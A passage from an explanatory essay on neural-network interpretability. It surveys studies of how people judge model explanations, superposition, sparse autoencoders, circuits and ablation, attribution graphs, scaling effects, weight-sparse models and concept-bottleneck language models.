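In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-variable model than in the hidden eight-variable one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The second experiment found no significant difference. In neither did people follow the visible model's advice more closely, although on ordinary apartments they would have done better, on average, to accept the model's price than to adjust it. (The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one.)

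Confidence in a model's predictions is not quite the same as feeling that one understands it. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, came closer by asking 201 medical students to rate how well different models explained their predictions. One group rated models that detected heart disease from 13 input variables, and the other rated models that looked for tumours in brain scans. The median ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

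| Model | Heart disease | Brain tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6 | 4 |
| Random forest (100 trees) | 5 | 4 |
| Linear regression | 4 | 3 |
| Support vector machine (a boundary between two groups) | 3.5 | 3 |
| Neural network | 2 | 2 |

Larger models did not consistently get lower ratings. The random forest scored about as well as a single tree and better than linear regression, which is a far smaller model. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) also found that users' ratings did not decline as steadily as theorists had assumed.

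However, the students never saw all 100 trees in the forest, so they may have been rating the picture of a tree. The network had no built-in explanation to show them, so its low score is unsurprising. In a second survey, 98 students rated the brain-scan network with various post-hoc explanations. The median rating was 2 with no explanation, and 6 when the display highlighted the part of the scan that mattered or showed similar scans with their results. The network was the same each time, so the students were judging the display. The survey did not test whether the display accurately reflected how the network worked.

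Even a faithful explanation may not help people predict a model's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an online experiment with artificial time series, in which the researchers knew the correct explanation and could introduce errors into it. People who saw explanations with fewer errors were not necessarily better at predicting the output.

People's ratings and preferences still give some indication of effort. In the study by Lage and colleagues, people rated rules as harder to use when they had more lines or more concepts, broadly in line with their response times. They were paid per task, which may have partly led them to dislike slow ones. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), 73 people compared solutions to optimisation problems, rather than trained models, and also tended to prefer the simpler ones.

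### When a hidden model is just as easy to predict

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, found no clear advantage for models that are supposed to be interpretable. They ran two studies with 168 people each. School staff worked with models that predicted whether a student would fail, and people in the property business with models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000.

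Each participant used one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one random forest whose workings were hidden. Some participants also saw the forest's SHAP values, a post-hoc estimate of how much each variable contributed to a prediction. Participants had to predict the model's output for one student or house, then identify the variable that mattered most to the model overall. Neither study found a significant difference between hidden and interpretable models on either task. In both studies, participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

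People with the decision tree did worst on the second task, even though they could see the whole tree. In the housing study, 71 of the 84 people with the linear regression chose the house's grade as the most important variable, as did 75 of the 88 with the forest and SHAP. Only 20 of the 76 people with the tree chose it, and many of the other 56 picked the variable in the tree's first question or one near an end point. A diagram that makes it easy to trace one case can evidently mislead people about the model as a whole.

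These results do not show that the forest's workings were easy to understand. Everyone, including those who used the forest without SHAP, received a summary of each variable's importance, so the second task was largely a matter of reading that summary. Some participants also misunderstood the question. Participants' own experience could have helped with the first task, since a teacher who sees poor grades can guess that a model will predict failure without knowing how the model works. Slack and colleagues used invented data, which prevented such guesses and may be why their models differed so much more.

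The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that the models were equally easy to predict, because each person answered only one question of each kind per model. Bell and colleagues say their participants understood what a model does but not how it works. That may be enough for a school deciding which students to tutor, but it does not overcome inference-opacity.

### From small models to modern networks

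The models that people could inspect in these experiments were tiny compared with modern networks. If a network multiplies by each of a billion weights once to process a piece of text, a person doing one multiplication per second, without sleeping, would need about 32 years to trace it. This arithmetic is enough to rule out tracing such a network by hand, but the experiments cannot show how quickly other kinds of understanding decline as models grow, or whether a good summary could stop the decline.

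The participants were also mostly novices who spent a short time with each model. In Bell and colleagues' studies, they spent an average of about ten minutes or less on the survey questions. Inference-opacity is about experts, who have more time and better tools. This difference matters because a volunteer could trace every multiplication in the modular-addition network and get the right answer, but still have no reason to suspect that the network was using waves.

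## Why are neural networks hard to read from the inside?

A network is trained to reduce an error that depends only on its outputs, so nothing in training rewards it for having units with clear meanings.

An engineer can mix a network's internal values without changing its behaviour. Suppose one layer passes on two numbers, *u* for how formal a text is and *v* for how positive it is. The engineer changes the weights so that the layer passes on *u* + *v* and *u* − *v* instead, and changes the next layer's weights to undo this. Every output stays the same, but each number now mixes formality with positivity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a change is possible wherever no nonlinear step comes between the two sets of weights, as with the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model.

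Single units are more likely to mean something where ReLU acts on each unit separately. For example, some units in image networks respond to curves. Others are *polysemantic*, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, call polysemanticity a major challenge for *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to translate a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand.

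### Storing three features in two numbers

One explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*: a network stores more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Its direction is a fixed pattern of activity across the units. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a tiny network that squeezes a list of feature strengths, *x*, into a shorter list, *h*, and then tries to restore it:

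*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. Multiplying by *W*ᵀ measures how far *h* points in each of those directions, and *b* is a list of biases.

With three features and two dimensions, the directions can be 120 degrees apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle seen from its centre. They are (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). Each has length 1, and the overlap between any two is cos 120° = −½. If the biases are zero, the network gives these results:

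| Features, *x* | Stored, *h* | Before ReLU | Output, *x*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A single active feature comes back exactly, because ReLU sets the two negative numbers created by the overlap to zero. Two active features each come back at half strength, and three cancel out.

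Whether this is a good arrangement depends on how often the features occur together. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability *p*, independently of the others. The squared error is zero when at most one feature is active, ½ when two are, and 3 when all three are. The average error is therefore

3*p*²(1 − *p*) × ½ + *p*³ × 3 = 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³

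The network could instead give two features a dimension each and always output *p* for the third, with an average error of *p*(1 − *p*). The two errors are equal when *p* is 1/3. The triangle's error is more than twice the alternative's if each feature is active half the time, but about 65 times smaller if each is active 1% of the time.

Training therefore favours overlapping directions when features are *sparse*, meaning that each is rarely active. Many features of language are sparse. For example, most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it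 kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without ReLU never gains from storing extra features, because nothing removes the interference between them.

Sharing numbers between features helps a network's accuracy but makes the network harder to read. In the triangle, the first stored number is −0.5 if the second or third feature is active alone. It is 0.5 if the first feature is active at half strength, or if the first and second are both at full strength. To tell these cases apart, a reader has to look at both numbers together and know the three features' directions in advance. A real layer has thousands of numbers, and the reader isn't given the directions.

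It also has room for far more overlap. A space with *n* dimensions has only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. (A larger network has more room for each feature, but it may also store more of them.)

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was unclear how far their results would apply to real networks. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues' November 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Units can become polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to give every feature its own. Some features also may not be single directions. For example, the modular-addition network described earlier places numbers around circles.

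### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

If a layer does store features in overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several of them on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google with about two billion parameters. The method works as follows:

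1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record one layer's activity at each *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens and a layer whose activity consists of 2,304 numbers.
2. An encoder converts those numbers into strengths for a much larger set of candidate features, in this case 73,728. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token.
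3. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results, to rebuild the original 2,304 numbers.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared error plus a penalty, *λ* × (sum of the strengths). Some designs limit the number of active features instead.
5. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. They usually leave this step to another language model, because there are too many features to check by hand.

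Early work on small language models found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, among other things. In the Gemma experiments, the autoencoders accounted for about 85% of the variance in the layer's activity. The remaining 15% or so could matter a great deal to some outputs and very little to others, because variance in activity doesn't measure the effect on the model's behaviour.

A good reconstruction does not prove that the autoencoder has found the features the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data, made by combining 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Some features were common and others very rare. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the true features and the best found 43%. Most of the features they found were common ones.

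The researchers then trained autoencoders on the language model with parts of them fixed at random values or kept close to them. In one version, every feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. These autoencoders scored almost as well as ordinary ones:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
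| How well single features match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise edits to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The dictionary can also change from one training run to the next. Barez and colleagues report that two runs on the same data often share fewer than half their features, although common features with clear meanings tend to reappear. Even when a feature has a convincing label, a researcher who relies on it to detect what the label describes can miss some cases. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already includes part of its direction.

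### Interpretable features in untrained networks

An untrained network should have no learned features to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model labelled each sampled feature. It was then shown passages with certain words marked and judged whether the marks fit the label.

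In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Labels were close to useless only in a control condition, where each word received new random numbers every time it appeared.

The text itself may explain this. Suppose a word's list of numbers is already a mixture of a few active features, *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is mostly zeros. Multiplying it by random weights *W* gives (*WD*)*z*. The same few features are active and only their directions have changed, so an autoencoder can still find them. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make activity sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

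Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained networks. In the deeper layers of trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract ideas, while features in random networks still responded to one token or a handful. The labelling scores did not reflect this difference. Earlier studies had also found clear gaps between trained and random networks, in one-layer language models and in chess-playing models, and the gap in Heap and colleagues' own results was wider for small models than for large ones.

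A feature's label describes when the feature is active, and that description could be accurate even if the feature has no effect on the output. A high labelling score is therefore weak evidence that the network computes anything interesting with the feature. To find out whether the feature affects the output, researchers have to change something inside the network.

### Circuits and ablation

*Ablation* means switching off part of a network and measuring how the output changes. Researchers set the part's activity to zero or replace it with its average, then run the rest of the network as usual. They use ablation to test proposed *circuits*, which are groups of parts that together carry out one identifiable task.

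One of the best-understood circuits in language models completes repeated phrases. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, use the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains the word "Aunt" again. The circuit relies on two *attention heads*, parts of a transformer that move information from one position in a text to another:

1. At "Sally", a previous-token head records that the word before it was "Aunt".
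2. At the second "Aunt", an induction head searches for a position with that record and finds "Sally".
3. The induction head copies "Sally" forward, which raises its score as the next word.

In a two-layer transformer with only attention heads, these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour. Ablating the induction heads makes such a model worse at using patterns from earlier in a text. The same principle applies in larger models, but other parts also contribute.

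Barez and colleagues describe two scores for a circuit. *Sufficiency* is the model's performance with everything outside the circuit switched off, divided by its normal performance. If a model normally gets 90% of answers right and the circuit alone gets 72%, sufficiency is 0.8, which leaves a fifth of the performance unexplained. *Necessity* is the share of performance lost when researchers switch off only the circuit.

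Testing whether a part is necessary can be misleading when many parts do the same job. In the earlier network that doubles its input, 500 units in the second layer each pass on the same positive number. Ablating any one of them changes the output from 2*x* to 1.996*x*, a loss of 0.2%. Someone who tested the units one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered, although together they produce the whole output. Training doesn't inherently favor keeping a task in one place, so real networks often contain several ways of computing the same answer.

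A circuit may also explain only some versions of a task. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months looking for the parts of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, involved in one task. They found a group that seemed to be responsible, but it performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) as evidence that other parts must have been involved. The unexplained share therefore depends on which versions of the task researchers test.

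### Attribution graphs

A circuit made of whole attention heads and layers is a coarse description, because each of these parts may handle many features. An *attribution graph* shows how individual features led to one particular output. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. They train a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a large dictionary of features that are mostly inactive. But it predicts what a layer of ordinary units will output from what goes in, so its features describe a computation and not just a state. A feature in one layer can also contribute to the output of later layers.
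2. They replace those layers with the transcoder's predictions to create a *replacement model*.
3. For the chosen text, they copy the original model's attention patterns, along with the factors it used to rescale its activity. They also add a correction at each layer, so that the replacement matches the original exactly.
4. With these values fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. The researchers draw the features as points and their contributions as arrows.

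In one of Sawant and Krejčí's examples, a feature for "Michael Jordan" and another for "sport" combine into one for a discussion about basketball.

The corrections in the third step hide how much the features miss. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers left out the corrections in an 18-layer language model and relied entirely on the transcoder, the most likely next word matched the original model's for only about 50% of texts. The graph also treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it cannot show why an attention head attended to one word and not another.

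An attribution graph explains only a single output, which is not enough to overcome inference-opacity. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard interference weights as a central obstacle to a general account. One such weight in the triangle is the connection of −½ from the first feature to the readout of the second. The two features are independent, and the connection exists only because they share a small space, but it makes one look like evidence against the other.

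For any single text, most features are inactive and most of these connections have no effect. Anyone describing the whole network from its weights has to separate the useful connections from the rest. Olah and colleagues studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid this problem.

One alternative is to split up the weights instead of the activity. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests such a method on the same kind of toy network. In that network, each column of *W* matters only when its feature is active, so the correct split is one piece per column. Researchers know of no correct split for a language model.

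### Do complex systems resist this kind of explanation?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think these difficulties come from a mistaken goal. They compare neural networks to the weather, living things and the mind, which all have huge numbers of parts with many weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists who study such systems usually start with large-scale patterns. Meteorologists do not predict rain by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

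Their second argument is that a short explanation probably can't capture everything an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie.

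They also point to disappointing results. In the language model BERT, researchers found a unit that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but when they tested it on a different collection of texts, it responded most strongly to other kinds. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

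The philosophers Kästner and Crook drew the opposite lesson from biology before this critique appeared. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that researchers should borrow the life sciences' strategies for discovering how a system is organised as a whole. Biologists cannot trace every molecule in a cell, but they have worked out how cells copy DNA. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and check against the model.

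The modular-addition network supports that view, since its 200,000 parameters carry out a four-step method. But people already knew a short rule for addition, while nobody knows one for writing a good paragraph or recognising a pedestrian in a photograph, and such a rule may not exist.

The argument about length therefore gives good reason to doubt that a large language model can be described both briefly and completely, but much less reason to doubt that a single behaviour can be described briefly. The induction circuit takes three sentences to describe, and the description would be just as short if the model were a thousand times larger. However, such a description cannot guarantee that nothing else in the model affects the behaviour, so the objection about unusual cases still stands.

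As an alternative, the AI Frontiers essay recommends *representation engineering*, in which researchers find a pattern of activity across many units that is associated with a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it to change the model's behaviour. Like the sparse autoencoders the essay criticises, this method relies on features being directions. The main difference is that researchers choose the property in advance and do not try to break the model down into parts.

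### Mechanistic interpretability in late 2026

Barez and colleagues describe the field's limits as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". This is a judgement about future research, and researchers disagree about how to act on it. Some aim for a complete causal account of a model, even if that takes great effort. Others settle for partial knowledge that helps with practical tasks such as monitoring a model or removing a dangerous ability.

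Both groups still lack good ways to tell whether an explanation is right. Studies use different measures, often report their best examples, and may not compare their results with those of simpler methods. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, so behaviour that develops over a long answer is hard to explain.

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by training networks that are easier to analyze, for example with most of their weights set to zero. Others ask language models to describe their own internal activity. Models can sometimes identify a concept that researchers have inserted into that activity, but not reliably. In a 2026 study, AI agents predicted how another model would behave if its situation were different. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than those that saw only the transcript.

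## Must larger neural networks be more opaque?

A larger network takes longer to read in full, but its individual parts and behaviors are not necessarily harder to explain. Many researchers expect them to be, and Venkatesh (2026) gives the usual reasons in *Architecture, Not Scale*. Larger models may contain more redundant copies of the same computation and spread each task over more parts, so that ablating a few of them changes little.

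Larger networks could instead be less opaque, because a network with more units might rely less on superposition and represent more of its features with a unit each. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this possibility in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*.

### Three tests from 2023

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues tried to automate the explanation of single neurons. They showed GPT-4 passages marked with a neuron's activity and had it write a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to guess the neuron's activity on other text. They usually scored the explanation by the correlation between the guesses and the real activity.

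A little over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. When the researchers applied the method to larger models, the scores "plummet", according to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). OpenAI's summary suggests that later layers may be harder to explain. The scores may also have been too high, since *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the explanations GPT-4 was most confident about.

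However, a neuron may be the wrong thing to explain. Bills and colleagues also searched one layer of GPT-2 for directions, or patterns across many neurons, that were easy to describe. On one version of the test, these directions scored 0.718 on average and the layer's neurons scored 0.147, though some improvement was inevitable because the search selected directions for their scores. Researchers have since turned to the features found by sparse autoencoders. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) labelled millions of these. The falling scores are therefore evidence that single neurons are harder to describe in larger language models, but the models might still be describable in other terms.

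Zimmermann and colleagues used people instead of GPT-4. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that did not, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Over 1,900 people did this for 767 units from nine image networks, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. They did slightly worse on the newest networks than on GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest, and no better on networks trained on 400 million images instead of one million.

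So the units in larger networks were no clearer, but they were not much harder to interpret either. The 80% figure overstates how well people understood any of the networks, because the test used the images with the most extreme effects. Performance fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme ones. The largest network was also only 13 times the size of the smallest, a narrow range compared with that of today's language models.

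The third test, the Chinchilla study mentioned earlier, looked at a whole task in a much larger model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla gives the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and a block of ordinary units, which makes 5,200 components. Just 45 of them accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter.

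The researchers had therefore found the last steps of the circuit using methods developed on models hundreds of times smaller. Some of the heads attend to the letter beside the correct answer and copy it to the output. They seem to locate that letter partly by its position in the list, such as "third item", but this explanation worked less well when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

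It is hard to say whether Chinchilla's size caused that. A 7-billion-parameter version chose the correct letter only 26% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing, so there was no smaller circuit for comparison.

### Counting the heads behind a task

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models (160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) and three Qwen2.5 models (0.5 billion, 1.5 billion and 7 billion) on the same tasks. The two families use different kinds of attention.

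In a standard attention head, each position in the text has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and converts the matches into weights that add up to 1. It then passes on the weighted average of the values. For head *i*, this is

softmax(*Q*ᵢ*K*ᵢᵀ / √*d*) *V*ᵢ

where *d* is the length of each query and softmax is the step that produces the weights. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. Each layer of the 7-billion-parameter model has 28 query heads and only four shared sets, so each set serves seven heads.

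Sharing is meant to save memory, not to make models easier to understand. While generating text, a model has to store the keys and values for everything that came before, and with seven heads per set it stores a seventh as much. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), a survey of attention methods, gives grouped-query and standard attention the same interpretability score, 6 out of 10, although one person assigned all the scores.

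Venkatesh tested three tasks:

- *Names*: completing a sentence such as "After Mary and John went out, John gave a mango to" with "Mary".
- *Repeated patterns*: continuing a random sequence that has appeared before, which is the job of the induction heads described earlier.
- *Facts*: completing a sentence such as "The capital of France is".

For each task, he ranked the heads by importance and ablated them one by one until performance dropped by 80%. The table shows how many ablations this took. The figures for facts cover only facts that all three models in a family got right.

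| Model | Names | Repeated patterns | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | no working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Within each family, the number of heads that had to be ablated did not rise steadily with size. Pythia-6.9B is 43 times as large as Pythia-160M but needed fewer ablations for names and facts. When Venkatesh tested each Pythia model on all the facts it got right, including those the others got wrong, the number fell from 135 to 36 to 4 as the models grew. For repeated patterns, the number rose from 22 in Pythia-1.4B to 28 in Pythia-6.9B, in line with the usual expectation, but the share of heads involved fell from about 6% to 3% because Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads and Pythia-1.4B has 384.

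Venkatesh's main conclusion is that attention type is a better predictor of how concentrated a circuit is than model size. The evidence is weaker here, partly because each ablation in Qwen2.5 removes more than an ablation in Pythia does. Removing a shared set of values affects all six or seven query heads that use it. Six ablations could therefore affect up to 36 query heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 42 in the 7-billion one, compared with 22 and 28 in the Pythia models of similar size. Counted this way, the circuits for repeated patterns are no more concentrated in Qwen2.5. The difference for shared facts remains large, with six or seven heads in Qwen2.5 and 50 or more in Pythia.

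The families also differ in their training data, training methods and how they divide text into tokens. Venkatesh acknowledges that separating these effects would require training matched models with and without grouped-query attention.

The entry is "1 or 8" because the paper's results table gives one ablation for facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but its text also says eight. The discrepancy affects Venkatesh's claim that recall of facts abruptly collapses onto a single bottleneck between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. If the paper's table is right, the smallest model already depended on one head, and only the location changed, from layer 4 to layer 0, the first layer.

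### Does the ablation break the whole model?

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the same shared set of keys and values in layer 0 is the most important one for both names and facts, although these tasks have little in common. Every later layer builds on the output of layer 0, so ablating something there might damage almost everything the model does. Damage to a task after such an ablation is therefore not enough to show that the ablated part belongs to a circuit specific to that task.

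As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head in a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that ablation is not always destructive, but not whether the head in layer 0 is specific to these tasks. A better test, which Venkatesh does not report, would be to ablate the layer 0 head and measure how well the model predicts ordinary text. If the model does badly there too, it needs the head in general, not just for these tasks.

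After the ablation, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. This could suggest that the ablated part has a more specific role, since a model that had lost all relevant information might give both names similar probabilities. It could also be a sign of general damage, because the wrong name appears twice in the sentence and the right one only once, and a badly damaged model might repeat the more frequent name.

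Even if the head is specific, finding it is only a first step. Counting heads shows which parts of the network a computation depends on, but not what those parts compute. A concentrated circuit helps by giving researchers less to examine, but even a small network can be hard to explain, as ARC's 432-parameter one was.

### Training networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed how models were trained, whereas the studies so far examined models as they were. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then had only a few connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many units.

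The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they ablated as many units as they could while keeping the error below a fixed limit. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code about equally well.

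The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections and works in two steps:

1. At the opening mark, one unit becomes active for either kind of mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to wrongly close a nested list with one bracket. The model did so, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a new kind of failure is better evidence that researchers understand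 a model than finding a small circuit is.

In these experiments, a larger network could be easier to understand. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it more accurate and its circuits smaller. The same number of connections was spread over more units, so each unit had fewer. Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total size fixed also made the circuits smaller, but it reduced accuracy.

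Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think models trained this way are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They worked out only three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

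Even the quotation-mark circuit is connected to the rest of the network. Its main parts have 41 such connections, and the task uses only nine. Understanding the whole model would also require explaining the other 32.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

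To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. This had to recover at least 75% of the lost accuracy, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%. A rule also failed if it applied to over half the text, since a rule that always applies would recover everything while explaining nothing. The strictest results came from ten samples of text that the language model had not seen when writing the rules:

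| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which does not match these figures.)

The gap between sparse and ordinary models is large, and it remained when different language models wrote the rules, although the percentages changed by up to 30 points on a less strict test. But 85% of the nonzero weights in the better sparse model had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a simple role that the rules could not express, because most rules depended only on a word and its close neighbours. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also acknowledge that the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes.

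A cheaper approach starts with a model that somebody has already trained. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a matrix of weights *W* by the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

*W* ≈ *AB*

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a small path, which reads from a few units and writes to a few others. Researchers can ablate these paths one at a time. In tests on models with up to 27 billion parameters, the method needed fewer connections than transcoders to account for the same share of a task. But in the larger models it replaced only one matrix. Yan and colleagues replaced all the attention and ordinary layers only in GPT-2 Small, where they had to retrain the nonzero values because small errors added up. Their main measure was again the number of connections, so the results show that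 circuits can be made smaller in large models, but are weaker evidence about whether people can understand them.

### Building named concepts into a model

Another approach, the *concept bottleneck*, makes the network first score a list of concepts that people have named, then calculate its output from those scores. For example, a model for knee X-rays might score "bone spurs" and "narrow joint space" before it estimates how severe the arthritis is. A doctor can see which concepts affected the estimate and correct any wrong score.

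In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They work at Guide Labs, which builds such models and so has an interest in showing that they scale well.

Steerling-8B has an ordinary transformer, followed by a concept module that splits the transformer's final list of numbers, *h*, into three parts:

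*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

The first part, *k*, comes from over 33,000 named concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine". The module multiplies each concept's direction by the concept's strength. The second part, *u*, comes from about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns. The remainder, *ε*, is whatever the other two leave out. The score of each possible next word is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, so it also splits exactly into a contribution from each concept and one from the remainder.

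The three parts add up to *h* exactly because *ε* is defined as the remainder, and they would add up even if the concepts were useless. The split is informative only if the remainder is small and the concepts' names are accurate. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained the model to predict which named concepts were present in a passage, to capture the rest of *h* with the unnamed ones, and to avoid overlap between the two groups. They also removed the remainder at random during training so that the model would rely on it less.

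To measure how the concept module affects error, they trained much smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computation. Some models wrote from left to right, and others, like Steerling-8B, filled in missing words. For both types, error fell at least as quickly with the module as without it as computation increased. For the left-to-right models, the fitted curves imply that ten times as much computation reduces error by about 15% with the module and 13% without.

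Madsen and colleagues describe the performance penalty as a small offset that stays fixed as models grow. They do not claim concept models will eventually overtake ordinary ones. The concept library has a fixed size, so it makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model whose transformer has 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Its large share holds back the smallest models, which makes the later improvement look steeper.

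The module's effect on performance at full size is less certain, because the researchers did not train a matching 8-billion-parameter model without it. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six other open models of similar size ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. Those models used between two and 16 times as much computation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts. In a test on smaller models, the researchers removed the remainder completely, so that every prediction had to go through the concepts. Performance fell enough that they put it back.

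### Does the concept model become easier to understand?

Madsen and colleagues report that their models became more interpretable with scale. They used four measures, and all of them improved as computation increased:

- how accurately the model detects named concepts
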